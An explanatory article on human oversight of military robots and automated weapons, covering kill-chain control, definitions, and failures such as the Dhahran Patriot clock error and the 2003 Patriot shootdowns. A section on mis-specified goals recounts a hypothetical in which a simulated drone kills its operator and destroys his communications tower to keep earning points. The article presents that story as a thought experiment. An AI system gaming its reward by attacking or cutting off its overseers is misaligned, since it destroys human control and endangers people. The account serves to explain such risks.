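# Human oversight of military robots and what happens when they fail in combat

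## What are military robots, and what does it mean for a person to oversee one?

A military robot is an uncrewed vehicle or largely automated weapon that armed forces use in the air, on land or at sea. In the Second World War, German soldiers steered small tracked vehicles full of explosives, called Goliaths, towards tanks and bunkers, and the Soviet army drove some of its tanks by radio. Today's robots are far more numerous and can carry out much more of an attack without a person. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Russia's war against Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times in September 2026. In April 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that his forces had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots.

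Human oversight is the work people do to keep military robots to their intended targets. It includes setting limits before a mission, watching the robot during the mission and stopping it if necessary, and finding out afterwards what went wrong.

### The machines

The most familiar military robot is the remotely piloted drone. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper sit in a ground station, often thousands of kilometres away, look through the aircraft's cameras over a satellite link and release its missiles themselves. A one-way attack drone carries its warhead inside and blows up with it. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers, typically flies to coordinates that its crew enter before launch. Some one-way drones, known as loitering munitions, circle over an area until a target appears.

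The Estonian THeMIS is a tracked land vehicle that hauls supplies and wounded soldiers and can also carry a machine gun. At sea, Ukrainian operators have steered Magura drone boats, small fast craft packed with explosives, into Russian warships. Automated air defences look less like robots because many never leave the ship or base they protect, but they are included here because their operation is largely automated, as an incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, can find, track and shoot at a missile without anyone pulling a trigger.

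It is hard to tell from the type of vehicle how much a person controls. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not select a target, while a drone of the same shape with a camera and recognition software may select its own. Telling them apart requires following an attack from start to finish.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to checking the result of a strike the "kill chain". The table divides it into six steps and compares a remotely piloted drone with a ship's gun in automatic mode.

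| Step | Remotely piloted drone (Reaper) | Air-defence gun in automatic mode (Phalanx) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The crew choose where to fly and where to point the camera; the autopilot holds the course | The crew switch the gun on; its radar sweeps the sky |
| Detect | A crew member notices a vehicle on the screen; software may help by marking moving objects | Software picks an object out of the radar echoes |
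| Identify | The crew compare the picture with intelligence and consult others | Software compares speed and course with those of an attacking missile; the operator can check the display |
| Decide | A commander or crew member with the authority to do so approves the attack | The gun opens fire if the object fits the profile, unless the operator intervenes |
| Fire | A crew member releases the missile and keeps a laser on the target; the missile steers itself to the laser spot | The gun aims and fires |
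| Assess | The crew watch the video to see what they hit | The radar follows the target and the gun fires on or stops; the crew review the engagement later |

Detecting an object and identifying it are different tasks. A sensor can reliably detect an object without providing enough information to establish what it is or whether it is a lawful target.

The "decide" row needs care because people often describe an automatic weapon as making a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, rejects that description. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) maintains that a human being always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. On that view, the ship's crew decided when they switched the gun to automatic. But their decision was more general than the Reaper crew's, because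 they chose to shoot at anything that behaves like a missile before any particular object had appeared.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe where the person stands in this sequence. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves the target. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones, which hunt Shahed-type drones, work this way. Outlook India (2026), citing the Ukrainian defence ministry, reports that the operator selects the target and orders the attack, and the interceptor then guides itself in. This still counts as having a human in the loop, even though nobody steers the last stretch. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), places "fire and forget" homing missiles in the equivalent category, provided an operator has selected their targets.

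With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx in automatic mode is the standard example.

When a human is out of the loop, nobody approves the target or can stop the attack after launch. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emissions and dives on the source. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, and it strikes whichever radar is transmitting there.

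These labels describe how people use a weapon more than the weapon itself. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final call to attack or abort. The drone could run with a person on the loop, but the company's design and its users' procedures reportedly keep a person in the loop. Many air-defence systems have a manual and an automatic mode, and the crew can switch between them in a moment. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give the example of armed drones on a reconnaissance flight whose overseers switch them to a strike mode after they find enemy positions.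 The change can also happen without anybody choosing it. If the radio link to a supervised drone fails and the drone is set to carry on attacking, the person is out of the loop.

That is one reason the labels make poor legal categories, and Outlook India notes that states have never agreed on them as such. Another is that the law of armed conflict places duties on people. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions, whichever label applies to the weapon. The labels are also hard to check from outside. In 2021 United Nations experts reported that Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries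 out the strike.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

For the US Department of Defense, a weapon is autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. To "engage" a target means to use force against it. The department expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so both the Harpy and the Phalanx in automatic mode qualify. Readers of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, could come away with a narrower idea, because its author equates autonomous weapons with "out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised ones. The Pentagon's own glossary treats supervised weapons as a subgroup. (The word "human" stood before "operator" in the 2012 version and has since gone. As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the new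 text defines an operator as a person, so the deletion seems to change little.)

The ICRC uses almost the same test, which is whether a weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its lawyers explain that sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflections, and software compares the measurements with a stored "target profile", such as the outline and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. When they match, the weapon strikes. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, concludes that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, and the user does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when and where.

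Both definitions depend on whether a person or the machine selects the target, and neither requires artificial intelligence. Both exclude machines that only navigate by themselves or home in on something a person has chosen. Lundgren and Wood, two philosophers who compare existing definitions, call this shared position the "standard view". Some governments have used stricter definitions. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the term "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which was so demanding that the ministry could declare it had no such weapons and planned none. It has since softened that wording.

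A mine explodes when somebody steps on it or drives over it, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regards it as a crude autonomous weapon. But the Pentagon exempts mines from its directive.

The American definition can be hard to apply. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has selected either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. "Any tank of this model" is too general. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether anyone selected those targets, so the swarm might count as either semi-autonomous or autonomous.

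International agreement has come slowly. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) was a draft from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. One clause stopped states from arguing that a weapon is not autonomous because a person set the parameters of its targets. In September 2026 the treaty's 128 member states agreed on the basic elements of a definition, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. The agreed wording largely follows the American definition but covers only weapons capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood doubt that this condition narrows the definition much, since falling debris from a missile interception can also kill people. The American text may change too, because the White House's *President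 Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) includes an order to the Pentagon to issue an updated directive.

### Oversight before, during and after use

When a weapon selects its own targets, people have to exercise most of their control over a strike in advance. Engineers design and test the weapon, and commanders then limit what it may attack, where and for how long. The ICRC considers the attack to begin when the weapon is activated, so the commander has to judge at that point whether every strike it could make while active, anywhere in the area, would be lawful. This looks feasible for a gun that fires only at fast objects heading for a ship on the open sea. It looks harder for a munition that spends an hour searching a town for vehicles, because the possible strikes are far more varied and change as people move about.

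During use, people watch the machine, approve its targets if its mode requires that, and stop it if something goes wrong. The ICRC says almost all autonomous weapons in service today have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene, though mines are an exception. Most are also used only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. The ICRC's lawyers fear that both practices are weakening as armed forces turn to swarms and "offensive" loitering munitions.

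Experts disagree about whether careful preparation can replace control during use. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broad human involvement in decisions on how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could in principle complete all of that before launch. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education website Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control in use. The disagreement seems to be about how much can change between activation and strike. Very little can change in ten seconds at sea, but over an hour in a town, a school bus can drive into the search area, and the commander who set the limits would have no way of knowing.

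After use, investigators read the logs, question the crew and examine what is left. Sometimes wreckage is the main evidence, as it was after a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The findings matter for the next mission because the same software may be running in hundreds of other machines. Armed forces do not always plan for this. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and those on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

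### Failure and unintended engagement

A failure is any case in which the robot does not do what its users intended. It may have broken down, or it may have worked exactly as designed in a situation its makers did not foresee. The US Department of Defense uses the word almost as broadly, and its list of causes includes coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

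An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. Failures and unintended engagements overlap only in part. A drone that loses power and drops into an empty field has failed without engaging anything, and so has an air-defence gun that does not fire while a missile hits its ship. An operator using a drone that works properly can still cause an unintended engagement by mistaking a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

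Lundgren and Wood observe that the definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that "can" select and engage targets. Read strictly, a rule based on it would not apply to a weapon that had lost this ability through a malfunction, just when the rule might be needed most. They propose adding "if properly functioning" to the definition, so that a broken autonomous weapon still counts as one.

Engineers usually design a lift to stop when it develops a fault. A design that puts a faulty machine into the least dangerous state available is called fail-safe. Stopping is not reliably safe for a weapon, because a gun that shuts down during a missile attack leaves the crew it protects exposed. A weapon is also built to destroy things, so a fault in identification can direct its full force at the wrong target even when every other part works. The US Department of Defense therefore asks for the risk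 of unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels" and rejects the lowest possible risk as the aim, because a weapon could achieve that only by never attacking.

An enemy has every reason to hack, jam or deceive a military robot, a threat that civilian machines such as lifts do not normally face. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than comparable machines in peacetime. A failure rate measured on a test range without enemy interference may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in battle.

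## In what ways do military robots fail in combat?

The glossary of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), lists what can make a weapon fail. The list has hardly changed since the directive's first version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2012. The table sorts the listed causes and gives an example of each.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
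|---|---|---|
| Human error | Somebody gives the machine a wrong input or order | Training data set off a false nuclear alert in 1979 |
| Human-machine interaction | The user misunderstands what the machine is doing | The destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017 |
| Malfunction | A part breaks | A circuit failed during the 1979 alert |
| Degraded communications | Information arrives late or not at all | A Patriot air-defence battery fought without its communications equipment in 2003 |
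| Coding error | The software calculates wrongly | A Patriot battery lost track of a missile in 1991 |
| Enemy action | An opponent blocks, fakes or alters what the machine receives | Wooden rocket launchers drew Russian cruise missiles in 2022 |
| Unanticipated situation | The machine works as built in conditions its makers did not expect | Patriot batteries set up for missile attacks faced a sky full of friendly aircraft in 2003 |

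Some of these examples involve crewed ships or warning computers, which are not military robots. Public investigations seem to cover such systems better than they do lost drones, and both fail in much the same ways.

### People, parts and signals

In 1979, somebody fed training data into the US missile warning computers just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. The computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began measures to retaliate. *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of how software contributes to military accidents, uses the episode to show how small faults can combine in ways that are hard to predict.

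The McCain collision killed ten sailors. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators who had trained on older equipment. Ding points out that investigators often clear the software in such cases because it met its specification. Under the Pentagon's broader definition, a control panel that confuses trained sailors is a failure even if its code is correct.

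The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) says that operators are most likely to experience "automation surprises" when a machine acts without an immediate instruction, they don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback. A robot that searches for targets out of its operator's sight could easily meet all three conditions.

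Poor communications can leave a working weapon and its crew with too little information. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 was still waiting for its communications suite from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

### The clock error at Dhahran

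On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot battery guarding Dhahran's air base did not fire. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, checked the Army's explanation against the program code, and its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), contains the figures used here.

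When a Patriot's radar detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the radar's next scan. The radar then processes echoes only from a small region, called the range gate, around that point. The system treats an object inside the gate as a confirmed Scud.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection, so the computer needs an accurate clock. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A computer cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary because the digits never end, just as they never end when one third is written as a decimal. The Patriot's computer kept 24 binary digits and dropped the rest, which made its stored value too small by about 0.000000095, or one part in a million.

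After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second. Multiplying that by the error gives

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the gate would move from the target as the battery kept running:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
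| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The target falls outside the gate after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had moved about five times as far as it took to lose a Scud. (The metres in GAO's table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

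A partial software improvement made an old and nearly harmless rounding error in the Patriot dangerous, according to Robert Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both clock readings are wrong by nearly the same amount, the error should disappear when the computer subtracts one from the other. But when programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they wrote a more accurate way of converting clock time and did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a slightly wrong time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

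Designers built the Patriot to shoot at aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, crews kept it in fixed positions for days. Israeli crews recorded its performance and noticed the drift, and their data reached the Patriot's project office on 11 February. Army officials thought the Israelis' long running times were unusual. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

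The Dhahran failure therefore belongs in several rows of the first table. A coding error killed people because the Army used the weapon in a way its designers had not expected and gave its crews a warning too vague to act on. Ding gives most weight to the distance between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the barracks.

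### Pictures unlike the training pictures

At Dhahran, investigators could point to the faulty instruction in the code, but software that recognises vehicles in camera images usually has no such instruction. Developers show it many labelled pictures, and it adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It may rely on any pattern that separates the pictures, including patterns that disappear in different weather or when a vehicle is under a net. Engineers call a mismatch between the training pictures and the conditions of use a "domain shift".

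*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports how camouflage affects such software. The researchers trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, all without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of seven of those types. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how well the software both locates vehicles and identifies their type. The detector scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

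Most of the vehicles were still plainly visible in these close-up pictures, but similar types were hard to tell apart once leaves or netting covered the details. The types included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, so in a war like Ukraine's, confusing types could mean mistaking a friendly tank for an enemy one.

Stein and colleagues then used image-generating AI to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9. Even adding plain black bars raised it to 62.6, apparently because the software learned to recognise partly hidden vehicles. But the image generator could not convincingly imitate multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering. Against real multi-spectral camouflage, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9 after the extra training, though a difference of that size could be chance. Developers can prepare a detector for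 an unfamiliar situation this way only if they anticipate the situation and can imitate it well.

Targets are even harder to detect from the air. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) describes a European defence consortium's tests of eight families of publicly available detectors on new footage from military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles. For small objects seen from the air, under about 32 by 32 pixels, none had an average precision above 10%. On large images of people, every detector scored at least 58% before any extra training.

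The scoring also penalized boxes that were slightly out of place, including some that left out a tank's gun barrel, so the 10% does not mean that the software missed nine vehicles in ten. The products were also civilian, and a detector trained on plenty of military footage should do better. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial.

Infrared cameras help at night but do not remove the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large shifts between collections of infrared drone images, which differ in place, time of day, altitude, weather and sensor. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), researchers ran one detector on four collections and measured how well the areas it marked overlapped with the real targets, where 1 is a perfect match. The results ranged from 0.608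 down to 0.001, with the lowest apparently on satellite images of tiny ships, which were very unlike the other images.

Arthur Holland Michel of UNIDIR distinguishes errors that testing has revealed from errors nobody knows about. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* covers his 2021 report on data problems, *Known Unknowns*. If tests show that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting. In a 2020 video, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles, but it marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets.

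Philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that commanders can limit where and when a weapon operates, but it is hard to choose limits that exclude a mistake nobody can foresee. If the software only advises a person, that person may look at the video, see that the supposed threat is unarmed and decide not to attack, whereas in an autonomous weapon the same mistake can lead directly to an attack.

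### Deception by the enemy

Decoys deceive sensors by imitating the targets that the sensors are meant to detect. In 2022 Ukrainian forces put out wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers. A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russian drones had spotted the replicas, which then drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles. In that case, people chose the targets, but a weapon that compares shapes or heat with a stored target profile would be open to the same trick, because an enemy would only have to reproduce the features in the profile.

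Spoofing uses false navigation signals to mislead a robot about its position. Signals from navigation satellites are weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with stronger imitations. The receiver then calculates a wrong position, and the autopilot steers to correct an error that does not exist. Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas demonstrated this in 2012 on a small civilian helicopter drone. Their false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so it descended towards the ground. Jamming is usually easier for a robot to detect because it only blocks the real signal, without replacing it.

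Some tricks that would hardly fool a person can fool software. Popular Science describes researchers who stuck tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. Others put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and software identified the apple as an iPod. In a war, someone might label a bomb to fool software in the same way.

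*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes a visual pattern designed to fool even detectors that combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one. The pattern exploits the detectors' reliance on the two images matching. Three common defences reduced its success rate from 78% to between 52% and 75%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that performs well in tests can be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags in use, because military vehicles may be rare among those it scans. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. If its software finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others, about 20 of its roughly 30 flags will be wrong.

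- It correctly flags 9.5 of the 10 military vehicles, on average.
- It wrongly flags 19.8 of the 990 civilian vehicles.
- It raises 29.3 alarms in total, of which 9.5 are right, or about 32%.

Two alarms in three are therefore for civilian vehicles. This may be tolerable if a person checks every alarm, since checking 29 vehicles is much less work than checking 1,000. But if the drone attacks whatever it flags, it will hit about 20 civilian vehicles and nine or ten military ones.

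The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the mix of vehicles. On a test range where half of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same software would raise 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be correct. A buyer who heard only that figure would be badly misled about how the software would perform over a town. Reducing false alarms also helps much more than finding the last few targets. If the software wrongly flagged 0.2% of civilian vehicles instead of 2%, about 83% of its alarms over the original area would be correct.

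The imbalance in a real war can be far greater. In the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to a Pentagon advisory board's review cited by Brookings. The board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1. If the batteries had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, they would have raised 41 false alarms that month, more than four for every real attack. The Army had prepared for heavy missile fire, which would have made an alarm much more likely to be genuine.

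### Goals that leave something out

A machine can also recognise everything correctly but pursue the wrong goal. Developers often train software by giving it points for results they want, and it learns whatever behaviour earns the most points. If the scoring leaves out a requirement the developers took for granted, the software may violate it. UNIDIR's 2016 study includes a wrongly specified objective among the causes of accidents with machine learning, and gives the hypothetical example of a weapon that keeps everyone out of an area, including its own side.

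In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, told a London conference a story that appeared to be true. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but its operator sometimes forbade a strike. The drone killed the operator for preventing it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send orders.

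News outlets around the world wrongly reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US military simulation. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force denied having run any such test. The story illustrates how a scoring rule can go wrong, but it is not evidence that any military drone has behaved this way.

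Simpler weapons that don't learn have a version of the same problem. A commander wants to destroy enemy missiles, but an automated air defence can only identify them by speed, course and radar echo, which friendly aircraft can sometimes match. The goal may also become outdated. UNIDIR's list of possible causes includes changes in the environment, or in the justification for using force, after launch. For instance, soldiers might surrender while a munition that can only recognise their vehicle is already on its way.

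### The same fault in every machine

A software flaw can disable many machines at once because every copy contains the same mistakes, whereas mechanical parts usually wear out at different times in different machines. The flaw at Dhahran had already appeared in Israel's Patriots, because any battery with that software would drift at the same rate if its crew left it running. Six batteries were protecting the airfields and ports of Dhahran. If their crews had switched them all on at the same time and run the same version, all six would have lost the ability to track Scuds at about the same hour.

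This makes it much less useful to have one robot check another. Suppose two drones use the earlier detector, which wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, and must agree before either attacks. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag only 0.04% of civilian vehicles. With the same software and nearly the same view, they would make most of the same mistakes, and the figure would stay close to 2%. Human soldiers also share misconceptions, but they rarely have identical eyesight, training and experience.

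An enemy who finds a trick that works on one drone can probably use it on the rest. Buying from several suppliers may help less than expected. The pattern in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* fooled its target detector about 89% of the time and two other detectors 91% and 59% of the time. The detectors may all depend on similar features of the images, which would explain why the pattern worked on all three.

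However, one software correction can repair a whole fleet, while changing the habits of thousands of soldiers is much harder. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to pass tests showing that engineers can reprogram them quickly. In 1991 the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran ten days after its release, partly because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Crews also had to shut a Patriot down for an hour or two to install each of the six new versions issued during the conflict. Radio updates can be faster today, but they need a connection and can spread new errors as quickly as corrections.

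### Why war is harder than roads or factories

A factory robot can do the same job thousands of times behind a fence. A self-driving car meets much more variety, but roads have signs and rules, and other drivers generally want to avoid a crash. In war, the enemy tries to deceive a robot and learns what works. If a detector recognises tanks by their turrets, crews will start covering the turrets, and last month's pictures will become less useful for recognising tanks next month.

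Good training pictures are scarce. The camouflage test by Stein and colleagues covered only seven vehicle types because they could not find suitable pictures of the others, and they had only four for multi-spectral camouflage. Car makers, by contrast, can collect data on public roads every day. By early 2016 Google had driven its self-driving cars more than two million kilometres and still wanted considerably more testing before selling them. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine an equivalent for weapons that choose their own targets.

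Military aims can also conflict with safety. A commander who wants to surprise the enemy may order radio silence, even though this stops the operator from seeing what a robot is doing. American commanders in the Gulf War decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. The Israelis did attach them, which is how the Army learned of the clock error. Even predictability, which car makers try to maximize, has a drawback in war, because an enemy who can predict what a weapon will do can prepare for it.

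## What happened when automated air defences killed the wrong people?

Automated air defences have a longer combat record than any other weapon that can fire by itself, except mines, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their accidents almost minute by minute. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner's movements correctly, but the crew misread the data. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, after the batteries' computers reported missiles that did not exist.

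### Two ways to fire a Patriot

Operators in a Patriot battery's control station see an icon for each object the radar detects, showing how the computer has classified it. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can still abort a missile in flight.

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the mode suited Safeguard because people would accept a very high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and its software handles ambiguous tracks poorly. When the Army introduced the Patriot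 in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to approve each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper about the dangers of automated command, but the Army kept using the automatic mode and later reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley says that after the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything. He is not a neutral source on this, but official reviewers criticised the same habits.

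### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second jet had just begun its descent, at about 5,500 metres, when a Patriot missile hit it and instantly killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so a Patriot battery is an obvious target. The battery sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their rules allowed them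 to fire in self-defence without permission from headquarters.

The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight path and other features, including its failure to answer the IFF question. The stored criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

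IFF failed on both the battery and the Tornado. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, but it had no Mode 1 codes loaded, possibly because of its poor contact with headquarters. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the jet had responded to any IFF query during the mission.

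The board concluded that a Mode 4 response would have prevented the shot. It is less clear whether Mode 1 codes would have helped, since a power failure might have disabled both modes.

The missing answer helped the computer to classify the jet as a missile, and it also seemed to confirm that classification when the crew looked for a reply.

The battery was still without its communications equipment, so the crew had only a limited picture of the airspace. The board thought a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Waiting would probably have corrected the mistake too, because the computer would have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Waiting was also risky, because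 the delay could have killed the crew if the symbol had been right.

The board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how the Army used it. The others included the route home, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriots were and where their missiles could reach. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

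US Central Command gave more weight to a fault in the jet. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials attributed the misidentification to the jet's failed transponder, the device that replies to IFF signals, and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The two accounts are compatible. The transponder did fail, but this led to a launch only because the criteria were so broad and the rules allowed the crew to fire based on those criteria alone.

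### The American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before a Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Meanwhile, Patriot screens sometimes showed ballistic missiles that did not exist. In a CBS report quoted by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot unit, described operators wondering whether a target was real. An American F-16 pilot also fired on the unit, because he had received a warning that a radar was targeting him and assumed it was Iraqi. Nobody was hurt.

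On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared on the system, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but he either did not know or did not remember that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready.

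The battery fired PAC-3 missiles, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker for the last part of the flight. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and the missiles hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

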